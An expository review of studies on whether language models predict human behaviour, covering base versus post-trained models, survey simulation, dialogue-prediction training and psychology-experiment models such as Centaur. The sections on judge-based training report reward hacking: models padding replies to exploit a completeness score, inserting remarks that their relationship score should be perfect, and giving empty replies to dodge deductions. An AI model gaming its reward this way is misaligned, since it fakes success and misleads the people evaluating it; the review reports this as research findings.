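Base models were also hard to use, because getting their better predictions requires finding a prompt that elicits them. When the researchers replaced the unfinished data record with an ordinary ending such as "Answer:", the total probability that the base models assigned to the decision tokens fell from about 90% to less than 10%.

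### A wider range of experiments

Games are a small part of human behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants see letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to say whether each is a real English word. A model reads the transcript up to each response and is scored by the log-probability it gives to the key the participant pressed.

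Binz and colleagues tested three families of open models, and the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. They measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. The average drop was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Psychologists usually call a $d$ of 0.2 small, so the harm from post-training was consistent but modest, and much smaller than the win counts for the games might suggest.

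Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation for post-trained models' worse predictions. If post-training raised a model's confidence without changing its top answer, its log-probabilities would get worse, but its top answer would match people's as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often. The games show this even more clearly. In bargaining, the correlation for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.39 in the base model to −0.27 in the post-trained one, so the post-trained model tended to predict acceptance where people refused.

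The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People reason with rules of thumb that lead to predictable mistakes, and training a model to reason correctly may stop it from predicting those mistakes. GPT-5 did not reproduce the curse of knowledge, which would fit this explanation, but no one has tested its base version.

Binz and colleagues found some loss in every area they examined, including risky choices, where Shapira and colleagues mostly found a gain. The difference may arise because the transcripts Binz's team used show a model the participant's earlier choices, whereas Shapira's team presented each lottery without any history. The teams also used different measures, and Binz's team predicted individuals' choices while Shapira's team predicted the share of people who chose each lottery.

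The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The gap could therefore be larger still in the strongest models of late 2026, but only their developers can measure it, because they do not release the base versions.

### Answering as a person and describing a population

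Post-training reduces accuracy more on opinion surveys. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave models a survey question and a description of a group, such as people who live in the southern United States, and compared the probabilities of the answer options with the group's real answers. They measured error by how far probability would have to move along the ordered options to match the real distribution. On OpinionQA, a set of about 500 Pew Research Center questions, the base version of Llama-2-7B had an error of 0.173, barely better than the 0.178 from spreading probability equally over the options. The post-trained chat version had a much larger error, 0.308, because it put most of its probability on a single option.

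Models may still have this knowledge after post-training. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions in the role of 100 people. In a check with 50 repeated calls, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question. The total variation distance between the role-played answers and the real results, which is the share of probability that would have to move to another option for the two to match, was 0.46. When they instead asked GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each option, the distance fell to 0.22.

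They also traced the problem through the training of OLMo 2, using tasks such as flipping a fair coin or choosing A 70% of the time. The average distance from the requested probabilities was 0.24 for the base model. It rose to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training alone doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, was slightly better at these tasks than the Qwen2.5 base model.

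Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared base and post-trained models on both ways of asking. They used 59 Pew questions about economic issues, for the whole population and for six groups such as Democrats and Protestants. In one test, a model answered each question in its own words 100 times as if in an interview, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. In the other, the model stated the percentages directly. The table shows the average total variation distance:

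| Model | Answering as individuals: base → post-trained | Stating percentages: base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 → 0.372 | 0.278 → 0.285 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 → 0.458 | 0.236 → 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 → 0.427 | 0.223 → 0.185 |

The base models' simulated interviews did not score well either, given that equal percentages for every option would score 0.271. They did better on a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option. They also reproduced which groups differ most from each other, but shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models exaggerated the differences to roughly twice their real size.

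The best result in either test was 0.142, from Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model that stated percentages. A strong post-trained model may therefore be the best choice for someone who only needs to forecast a survey, but there is reason to prefer a base model for simulating a varied crowd of people. Base models may also be better at simulating users. In a preliminary test of one pair of models, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter base model behaved more like real people asking an AI for writing help than its post-trained version did.

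### Recovery and acquisition

If post-training makes a model worse at predicting people, and training it on human behaviour then improves its predictions, the model could have recovered an ability it had after pretraining or learned something new. Only new learning would show that pretraining had left something for the model to learn about predicting people.

With $E$ for the error in predicting people, the improvement in a post-trained model splits into two parts:

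$$E_{\text{post}} - E_{\text{trained}} = (E_{\text{post}} - E_{\text{base}}) + (E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{trained}})$$

The first bracket is what post-training cost, and the second is the improvement over the base model. Suh and colleagues provide all the necessary figures, because they trained both versions of Llama-2-7B on other survey results. The second set of questions comes from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs:

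| Model | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Base, after survey training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Chat, after survey training | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| New sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On OpinionQA, survey training reduced the chat model's error by 0.199. Of that reduction, 0.135 only brought the chat model back to the base model's level, and the other 0.064 was an improvement on the base model. A study that tested only the chat model would have made the gain over the base model look about three times as large as it was. On the General Social Survey, three-quarters of the chat model's improvement only brought it back to the base model's level.

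This split is only a guide to what happened inside the model. The base model was hardly better than assigning equal probability to every option, so getting back to its level mostly meant no longer putting all the probability on one option, which a model could do without regaining any knowledge of public opinion. The improvement beyond the base model could also include some recovery, if the base model knew more about the groups than its responses to the prompts showed. Suh and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt, including one with five solved examples, and none brought Llama-2-7B below 0.173. That makes acquisition more likely but doesn't prove it, since base models can be very sensitive to the form of a prompt.

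The comparison with the post-trained model still shows whether post-training did lasting harm. After survey training, the two versions were almost equal on OpinionQA, but the chat model remained clearly worse on the General Social Survey, at 0.148 against 0.121 for the base model (lower is better). A developer who wants to predict people may therefore do better to start from the base model.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, started from base models, partly because of the results from Psych-201. They trained the models on choices from 160 psychology experiments and compared each one with its own base version on participants who were not in the training data. The average improvement was 0.188 nats per response. None of this can come from repairing damage done by post-training, but some may come from learning the format of the experiments. The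 improvement was smaller for larger base models, falling from 0.203 nats for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.138 for one with 14 billion, because the larger model already predicted people better before training.

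## Training a model on what people say next

In most psychology experiments, participants choose from a few options. A conversation is a richer record of behaviour, because each reply depends on how the speaker understood the last remark and what they want to happen next. Gandhi and colleagues base their case for behaviour training on this richness. They argue that predicting a speaker's next turn rewards a model for inferring the speaker's beliefs, intentions and the social situation, which is nearly the same argument Andreas makes about authors. They suggest that a model trained this way may come to understand people better in general.

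This alone gives little reason to expect more from training on dialogue than from pretraining. But Gandhi and colleagues add a different objective, in which the model reasons in writing before it predicts and is rewarded for reasoning that improves the prediction. They contrast this with programs that add memory and character descriptions to an existing model, because these rely on human engineering and learn little from records of behaviour.

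They also write that a model "must" reason implicitly about the speaker's mind to anticipate the next turn accurately. That may be true of a nearly perfect predictor, but a model can improve a great deal just by learning that replies are short, so whether the argument works depends on where the improvement comes from.

### Four ways to train the same model

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a post-trained model with about 3 billion parameters. They chose it over the base version because it followed formatting instructions more consistently. The data came from DailyDialog, a collection of short conversations between two speakers, with 11,118 conversations used for training. Each example pairs a conversation up to some point with the turn that follows, so a conversation with eight turns gives seven examples. This produced 76,052 training examples and 7,069 validation examples.

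The experiment varied what the model was rewarded for and whether it wrote a chain of thought first:

| Reward | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's score | Reinforcement learning on replies | Reinforcement learning on thoughts and replies |
| Log-probability of the real reply | Supervised fine-tuning | Hidden-variable training |

The judge was another copy of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. For each conversation, the model being trained wrote 16 candidate replies. The judge compared each one with the real reply and gave it up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information. Reinforcement learning then raised the probability of the candidates that scored above the average of the 16.

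The log-probability conditions need no judge. Without a chain of thought, the method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Adding a chain of thought requires some mathematics, because the records contain what people said but not what they were thinking.

### The chain of thought as a hidden variable

Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the real reply and $z$ a thought that the model might write in between. The probability that the model gives to the reply is an average over all its possible thoughts, weighted by how likely it is to have each one:

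$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

There are far too many possible thoughts to add up, and Gandhi and colleagues report that optimising this quantity directly is unstable. They use Jensen's inequality instead. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] = \mathcal{L}$$

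Here $\mathbb{E}_z$ means the average over thoughts that the model samples after reading $x$. The right-hand side, $\mathcal{L}$, is a lower bound on the log-probability, and a few sampled thoughts are enough to estimate it.

Suppose a child shows her mother a rash, and the model has just two possible thoughts about what the mother will say. After one of them, it gives the real reply a probability of 0.4, and after the other 0.1. (Whole replies really have far smaller probabilities.) The table shows what happens when training makes the better thought more likely:

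| Probability of the better thought | Probability of the reply | Log-probability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −0.99 | −1.05 |

To find out how the weights should change, take the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$. The weights affect both how likely each thought is and how likely the reply is after it, so the product rule gives two sums:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x, z) + \sum_z \log p(y \mid x, z)\, \nabla p(z \mid x)$$

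Replacing $\nabla p(z \mid x)$ with the equal quantity $p(z \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)$ turns the last sum back into an average over sampled thoughts. Subtracting a constant $b$ leaves that average unchanged and makes estimates of it less noisy:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(\log p(y \mid x, z) - b)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

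The left-hand term is supervised fine-tuning with a thought placed before the reply, and the right-hand term is reinforcement learning on the thoughts. In the example, when both thoughts are equally likely, $b$ is their average score of −1.61. The better thought scores −0.92, which is 0.69 above $b$, so training makes it more likely and makes the worse one, which scores −2.30, less likely.

This objective is awkward for modelling minds because thoughts about a speaker's intention help only when the conversation already contains evidence of it. Suppose half of all mothers in this situation would offer comfort and half would ask questions, and nothing in the conversation shows which this mother would do. A model could guess her intention in its thoughts, picking each possibility half the time and then giving the matching reply a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Its bound would be (ln 0.9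 + ln 0.1)/2 = −1.20. A model whose thoughts don't commit to either would give each reply a probability of 0.5 and get −0.69. Averaged over their thoughts, both models predict equally well, but the objective favours the one that doesn't guess.

### The results

Two annotators compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. They chose the more natural and appropriate reply or called it a tie, so a model that imitated people perfectly would win about 50% of the time.

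| Training | Mean log-probability | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Hidden-variable training | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, no chain of thought | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with chain of thought | −10.2 | 0% |

The log-probabilities must be averages per token, since −1.24 for a whole reply would mean that the model typically gave the exact wording an implausibly high probability of 29%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore raised the typical probability of the next token from about 3% to 18%, and hidden-variable training raised it to 29%.

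The win rates of the two best methods are too close to show which is better. They differ by 2.5 percentage points, or five of the 200 judgments, and each has a standard error of about 3.5 points even if all the judgments are independent. The 13-point improvement over the untrained model is more likely to be real. But the annotators chose the more suitable reply, so a model could do well by writing bland replies that suit almost anyone, without predicting what this speaker would say.

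Gandhi and colleagues also give examples in which hidden-variable training seems to have improved social reasoning. In the conversation about the rash, the real mother says she had better take her child to the doctor. The model with hidden thoughts writes that she will call the doctor and stay at home with the child. The fine-tuned model writes "Maybe you should go to the doctor", as if the child could go alone. When someone says their cat has run away, the fine-tuned model asks a question that the speaker has already answered, while the other model replies with sympathy. The argument predicts differences like these, but two chosen examples can't show how common they are.

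### Whether the thoughts helped

The gap of 0.48 nats per token between the two best methods is the main evidence that reasoning helps a model predict people. If anything, the gap understates the benefit, because a score estimated from single sampled thoughts is a lower bound on the true log-probability.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, give a reason for doubt. They trained the same model with essentially the same objective on other kinds of text. On short answers to mathematics problems, the thoughts helped. On long answers, the model almost stopped writing thoughts, and the method did no better than supervised fine-tuning:

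| Data | Log-probability after fine-tuning | Log-probability with thoughts | Length of thoughts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, short answers | −0.69 | −0.44 | 222 → 381 tokens |
| General instructions, long answers | −0.891 | −0.890 | 84 → 17 tokens |
| Mathematical proofs | −1.017 | −1.017 | 226 → 5 tokens |

The lengths include about five tokens of formatting, so the thoughts about proofs had almost disappeared. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues added a penalty for short thoughts, the thoughts were longer but the predictions got worse.

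Replies in DailyDialog average about 15 tokens, so they are closer in length to the short answers, but like the long answers, they have no single correct version. Gandhi and colleagues do not report how long the thoughts were after training, so it's unclear whether the model still reasoned about the speakers or had nearly stopped. They also used different training settings for the two methods, including a learning rate ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning. Those differences could account for part of the gap.

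### How the models gamed the judge

The models trained on the judge's scores learned to raise them. After about 1,000 steps, the model without a chain of thought scored about 1.4 out of 2, and the model with one scored about 1.8. But their replies became long and fussy. They restated details of the conversation, asked needless questions, repeated recent turns word for word and sometimes offered several alternative replies in brackets.

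These tricks worked because replies were scored for completeness. A reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to include what the real speaker said, and its completeness score does not fall when it also includes things the speaker didn't say. The researchers filtered out some of the tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model found others.

The judge was also weak. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which would have cost too much to use for training. Before the experiment, the researchers tested four scoring criteria on 50 samples that people had rated. Even Claude's scores correlated with people's at only 0.34 for "intentionality" and 0.35 for style, compared with over 0.5 for similar meaning and completeness. They therefore dropped intentionality, the criterion closest to social reasoning. The failure is good evidence against using a small judge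 with these two criteria, but much weaker evidence against judges in general.

The judge-trained models did not win a single comparison with real replies, which is much stronger evidence of failure than the fall in log-probability. Reinforcement learning often lowers the probability a model gives to reference answers even when the model is improving. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, its success rate rose from 14% to 38%, while its log-probability for the reference answers fell from −2.57 to −3.55.

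### Stronger judges and real people

Later work with stronger judges got better results. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, collected 216,000 real responses from 26,000 people, including comments on news videos, book reviews, Reddit posts and emails. They trained Qwen3-8B on them in several ways, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored how well each model's responses matched the key points of the real ones, on a scale that runs up to 100:

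| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with invented thoughts | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on the judge's score | 10.3 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

HumanLM, the paper's own method, also trains the model to describe the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, goals and emotions. The judge checks these descriptions against the real response.

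Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on this measure. Wu and colleagues found that its responses copied people's tone well but often took the opposite side. This is a serious problem for the idea that a model learns what people think by imitating their replies.

The two studies disagree partly because one measures log-probability and the other uses a judge's score. In each, the best method was one whose training resembled the test. Comparisons by people are more neutral. Wu and colleagues asked 111 people to write their own response to a Reddit post and then compare it with responses from three models. HumanLM's response was the most similar for 41.4% of them, the untrained model's for 30.6%, and that of a model trained only on the judge's score for 27.9%. Training on the judge's score alone had therefore improved that score without making the responses noticeably more like people's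 own. This comparison did not include supervised fine-tuning.

A judge can also score how human a reply seems, instead of how closely it matches the real one. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 397-billion-parameter judge a person's earlier messages, the person's real reply and the model's reply. The judge rated which reply the person had written, and the model's reward rose with how convincing its reply was. The researchers capped the reward because, in early experiments, the model had learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

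Wang and colleagues compared their judge rewards with a version of Gandhi and colleagues' log-probability method on real chatbot conversations and Reddit threads. The log-probability method did worse than both kinds of judge reward when Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the replies. However, Wang and colleagues had dropped the supervised fine-tuning term from the gradient to make training more stable, so this was not a fair test of the full method. Their version rewarded useful thoughts but did not directly train the model to write the real reply after them.

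They also asked 360 people to pick which of two replies the real user had written. These are the rates at which people picked the model's:

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for seeming human | 57% | 50% |

In the chatbot conversations, people already couldn't tell the fine-tuned model's replies from real ones. The 57% is higher than perfect imitation would achieve, so this model's replies must have matched people's idea of how a user writes better than users' own replies did. A high win rate therefore doesn't guarantee accurate prediction.

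Strong judges did not stop gaming either. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 23 tasks that involve simulating people. In one task, a model learned to insert remarks into the dialogue saying that its relationship score should be perfect. It did this in 20–25% of cases until the researchers added a detector and a penalty. In another, the judge deducted points for mistakes, so the model learned to give replies such as "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. Gandhi and colleagues' models had learned to ramble because their judge rewarded completeness.

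### Where DailyDialog's conversations come from

Li, Su and colleagues (2017) built *DailyDialog* from 13,118 conversations on websites where learners practise English, and corrected the spelling automatically. *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2022) describes these as conversations that people prepared for teaching English as a second language, so the dataset is not a record of people talking.

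The same person probably wrote both sides of such a dialogue, knowing where it was going. The mother with the sick child is therefore a character, like Maxi, and a model that predicts her reply is predicting how writers of teaching materials imagine a conversation. Pretraining already covers that kind of behaviour. The dialogues are also unusually tidy: they last about eight turns and usually stick to one topic. Li and colleagues point out that speakers answer each other's questions politely and that 28% of the conversations end happily. Real speakers interrupt, change the subject and misunderstand each other, which is when a listener most needs to work out what someone is thinking.

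The conversations could easily have been in Qwen's pretraining data, since they came from public websites and the collection had been online for years before the model was trained. Qwen's developers have not released that data, so outsiders cannot check. The model's poor score before the additional training suggests that it could not recite the dialogues, though an unfamiliar format might have hidden memorised text. If the dialogues were in the pretraining data, some of the improvement would be recovery in the crude sense that training helped the model recall particular texts.

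Evidence of overlap is stronger within DailyDialog itself. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) found in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* that 23% of its test examples are identical to training examples, probably because the websites shared teaching materials. When they trained a small model on the original data and gave it the line "Nice to see you, Patrick", it answered "Bob! I hear your team won the match". This matched the real reply exactly, although the model could not have worked out Bob's name through social reasoning. On a measure of how many words and word pairs match the real reply, the model scored about 34 on the original test set and 8 after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

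Wen and colleagues report that the original collection had 76,052 training and 7,069 validation examples. Gandhi and colleagues report the same two numbers, so they almost certainly used the version with duplicates. As an invented example, suppose a model scored −0.2 per token on replies it had memorised and −2.2 on new ones. With 23% duplicates, its average would be −1.74, almost the same as the −1.72 that Gandhi and colleagues report for supervised fine-tuning. The true effect may be much smaller, but readers can't tell from the reported averages how well the model predicts replies it has never seen.

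### Style and format

Much of the remaining improvement may come from learning the style of the replies. Wen and colleagues print examples from DailyDialog with a space before the punctuation, as in "Do you have a fever ?" An untrained model would give this spacing a low probability. If training raised the probability of each of these punctuation marks from 0.01 to 0.99, the gain would be ln 99 = 4.6 nats per mark. With two such marks in a 15-token reply, the average would rise by about 0.6 nats per token, a third of the improvement from supervised fine-tuning, without the model learning anything about people. Gandhi and colleagues may have cleaned up the spacing, but length, vocabulary and politeness could have similar effects.

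The paper's results suggest that format mattered. The untrained model scores −3.56 in the main comparison, but the training curve for the hidden-variable method starts at about −2.4. The paper does not explain the difference, though it reports that refining the prompt's instructions had a substantial effect on training. If the prompt explains the difference, it accounts for about half of the total improvement from −3.56 to −1.24. Most of the other half came in the first 100 training steps, which fits a model picking up a style better than one slowly learning to understand speakers.

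Post-training had also taught the starting model to write like an assistant. Some of the gain may have come from undoing that style, but it's impossible to tell how much without results for the base version.

Other studies confirm that a model can match people's style without matching the content of what they say, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 seemed hardly more human than an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, because its replies were wordy and full of hedges. But on Reddit it matched what the real person had said notably well. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite in their fine-tuned models, which got the tone right but the opinion wrong. A single log-probability measures style and content together. A model that predicts an angry, misspelled rant in favour of a policy may also give quite a high probability to a similar rant against it, since the two share most of their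 words.

Style is part of how people behave, so a simulated customer who writes like a chatbot is of limited use. But a more human style is not evidence that predicting dialogue teaches a model to infer beliefs and intentions.

### Models trained to play the user

Companies and researchers often test chatbots on simulated users, and this has led to larger experiments with real conversations. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train models, called UserLM, to write the person's messages instead of the chatbot's. Before each conversation, the model receives a short summary of what the user wants. GPT-4o wrote these summaries after seeing the whole conversation, so they may contain information that wouldn't be available when predicting a live user.

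UserLM learned some human habits beyond style, such as when to end a conversation. On a measure of how well models predict that point, where 100 is perfect, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM scored 64 and GPT-4o scored 1, because GPT-4o almost never ended the conversation. In another test, each model played a user who had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM.

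Such differences affect how good an assistant appears. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM repeated itself, left out optional details and added demands of its own. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, though they did not run the same tasks with real people.

Other projects have extended the idea. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) trains a model on records of people role-playing with chatbots to predict either the person's next message or their decision to quit. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains AI agents with a trained simulator in place of GPT-5.5, and the agents then did better with all nine simulated users in the tests. This is evidence that the simulator is good for training agents, but the ability that transferred was the agents', not the simulator's. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026)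 trains models through conversations with simulated users. These conversations are cheap to produce, but a model can learn from them only what the simulator already gets right about people.

### Whether the gains transfer

Naous and colleagues tested UserLM on PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots that the model had not trained on. On new users from the collection it trained on, the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity fell from 48.1 to 4.3, a gain of 2.4 nats per token. On PRISM it fell from 40.9 to 7.4, a gain of 1.7 nats. About 70% of the gain carried over to PRISM, so the model had not just learned the peculiarities of one dataset.

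But both collections consist of people typing to chatbots, and some of the gain probably came from learning that format. Before this training, and without the summaries, the 8-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity of 98 on the original collection, while the 1-billion-parameter one had 38. Larger models normally predict text better, so the larger one probably handled the prompt badly, and some of its later improvement would have come from correcting that.

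Wang and colleagues found transfer between slightly less similar kinds of conversation. They took models trained on open-ended chat and tested them on conversations in which people were trying to complete a task. The reward for seeming human raised the fine-tuned model's rating from 3.3 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and its similarity to the real replies from 0.18 to 0.32. The researchers did not report results for the untrained model. Neither they nor Naous and colleagues tested theory of mind.

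Zhou and colleagues trained models to predict what people say next, using the largest corpus of any of these studies. It contains 21.4 million interactions from 62 sources, including chat logs, Reddit threads, negotiations and psychology experiments. It has about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what developers used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. Training on it cut Qwen3-8B's perplexity on people's turns from 12.5 to 5.0. The trained models also wrote replies about as long as people's and used far fewer lists and headings.

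An experiment with a much smaller model (0.6 billion parameters) suggests that different kinds of social data teach different things. The researchers trained separate copies on conversation, social skills, reasoning about mental states, role-play, and judgments and preferences. On each kind of data, the copies trained on other kinds typically had 1.5 to 2.7 times the perplexity of the copy trained on that kind. If predicting what people say mainly taught a general understanding of minds, the copy trained on conversation should have come closer to the mental-state copy on the mental-state data. Part of the difference will again be format, since questions about false beliefs are written very differently from small talk.

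The most direct evidence comes from four tests of theory of mind and social reasoning. The table shows how the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B did before and after training on the whole corpus, with no reinforcement learning:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FanToM | 23% | 66% |
| HiToM | 62% | 56% |
| ParaToMi | 67% | 68% |
| Social-R1 | 54% | 44% |

The only large gain was on FanToM, and the corpus includes FanToM training data. The other scores stayed about the same or fell, but each test had at most 100 questions, so those changes could be due to chance. Training on 10 billion tokens of human behaviour, including some questions about mental states, therefore did not noticeably improve this model's social reasoning on the tests where it already did reasonably well.

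By contrast, the base version appeared to improve on the same four tests, with scores rising from 23%, 12%, 19% and 37% to 62%, 54%, 72% and 42%. But before training on the corpus, it was probably failing to answer in the required form. It averaged 26.9 across all 23 tasks, while a base model half its size from the same family averaged 47.8. After training on the corpus, the larger model's average rose to 41.1 and the smaller one's fell to 39.4. Reinforcement learning then raised both averages above 60, but that stage used training questions from the same tests or closely related ones.

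## Training on recorded choices and survey answers

A model trained on conversations can improve partly by imitating style, such as the length and politeness of the replies. A record of which of two keys someone pressed in an experiment contains much less style to imitate. Training on recorded choices and survey answers is therefore a cleaner test of whether behaviour training teaches a model what people do. These records also capture behaviour that people rarely write about, such as which of two slot machines a player tries after a loss.

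### Centaur and Psych-101

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained on the results of psychology experiments. Its training data, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The same team later compiled a larger dataset, Psych-201, and used it to show that post-training makes models worse at predicting human behaviour.

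Each person's session becomes a text. In one experiment, participants learn a rule that sorts shapes into categories R and C. The transcript gives the instructions, then reports that the participant saw a small white triangle, pressed R and learned that R was correct, and continues in the same way for every shape. During training, only the participant's responses count towards the score. With $H$ for the positions of those responses in the transcript, training minimises

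$$-\sum_{t \in H} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Psych-101 has about 24 tokens for every choice, so training on all of them would mostly have taught the model to predict instructions and descriptions. Scoring only its predictions of the responses avoids this problem, which pretraining also has because few of its tokens depend on what somebody decides.

Binz and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They left its weights unchanged and added small trainable components called adapters, equal in size to 0.15% of the model. Centaur trained on 90% of the participants, and the researchers tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows mean log-probabilities for people's responses, including those from specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks:

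| Test | Llama | Centaur | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, known experiments | −0.58 | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | −0.63 | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| Slot machine game with a third machine | −0.62 | −0.42 | −0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | −1.92 | −1.65 | – |

The new story used magic carpets instead of spaceships in search of treasure. On known experiments, training raised the typical probability the model gave to a person's response from about 56% to 64%. But even before any training on behaviour, Llama was almost as good as the specialised models, which is a point in favour of pretraining.

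Very little of Psych-101 is social. It mainly covers choices between gambles, learning which option gives the highest reward, memory, sorting things into categories and planning several steps ahead. Oh and Gobet list the 46 experiments used to test models on new participants, and none obviously requires thinking about another person. In one, people recall strings of digits, and in another they decide how far to inflate a balloon that may burst.

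Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on economic games and moral decisions, which they had left out of its training. They report that it predicted people's choices well in both, while smaller models and models without the training did so less consistently. This is some evidence that learning from solitary choices helps a model predict social ones.

Centaur also took the place of a participant who had to predict how others would play four economic games. It was right about human players 64% of the time, but only 35% of the time about artificial players whose choices had matching statistics. People in the original study showed the same pattern. On this test, the researchers compared Centaur only with people, so its success may be due to pretraining.

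### Whether larger models still benefit

If larger base models predict people better, behaviour training might eventually have nothing to add. Oh and Gobet tested this by training fourteen base models from four families on Psych-101, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. They then compared the models with their untrained versions on new participants in 38 of the known tasks, and on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that the training data did not contain. These are the mean log-probabilities, before and after training, for the smallest and largest models in the two main families:

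| Model | New people, known experiments | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | −0.73 → −0.53 | −1.03 → −0.92 |
| Qwen3, 14B | −0.65 → −0.51 | −0.87 → −0.79 |
| Llama 3, 1B | −0.83 → −0.54 | −1.15 → −1.03 |
| Llama 3, 8B | −0.67 → −0.51 | −0.97 → −0.88 |

On known experiments, the eight models in these families gained 0.188 nats on average, and none of that gain came from reversing the effects of post-training. The gain fell from 0.295 to 0.158 nats as the Llama models got larger, and it also shrank with size for Qwen3.

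If the Llama trend continued, the gain would fall to about 0.02 nats at 70 billion parameters. Centaur is that size, and its gain over Llama was 0.14 nats. The two studies differ in details such as numerical precision, but the gain clearly had not vanished at that size.

After training, all eight models scored between −0.54 and −0.51 on known experiments, and Centaur scored −0.52 in Oh and Gobet's own test. Oh and Gobet interpret this narrow range as a sign that the models are close to a ceiling. People's choices are partly random, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every one. If a base model reached this ceiling, training on these experiments would be unnecessary. The base models in the study are well short of it, since the trained 0.6-billion-parameter model scored much better than the untrained 14-billion-parameter model.

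Model size matters much more on unseen experiments. Untrained Qwen3-14B scored −0.869 on these, and of the fourteen trained models, only the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters did better. A large untrained model may therefore predict behaviour in a new kind of experiment better than a small trained one.

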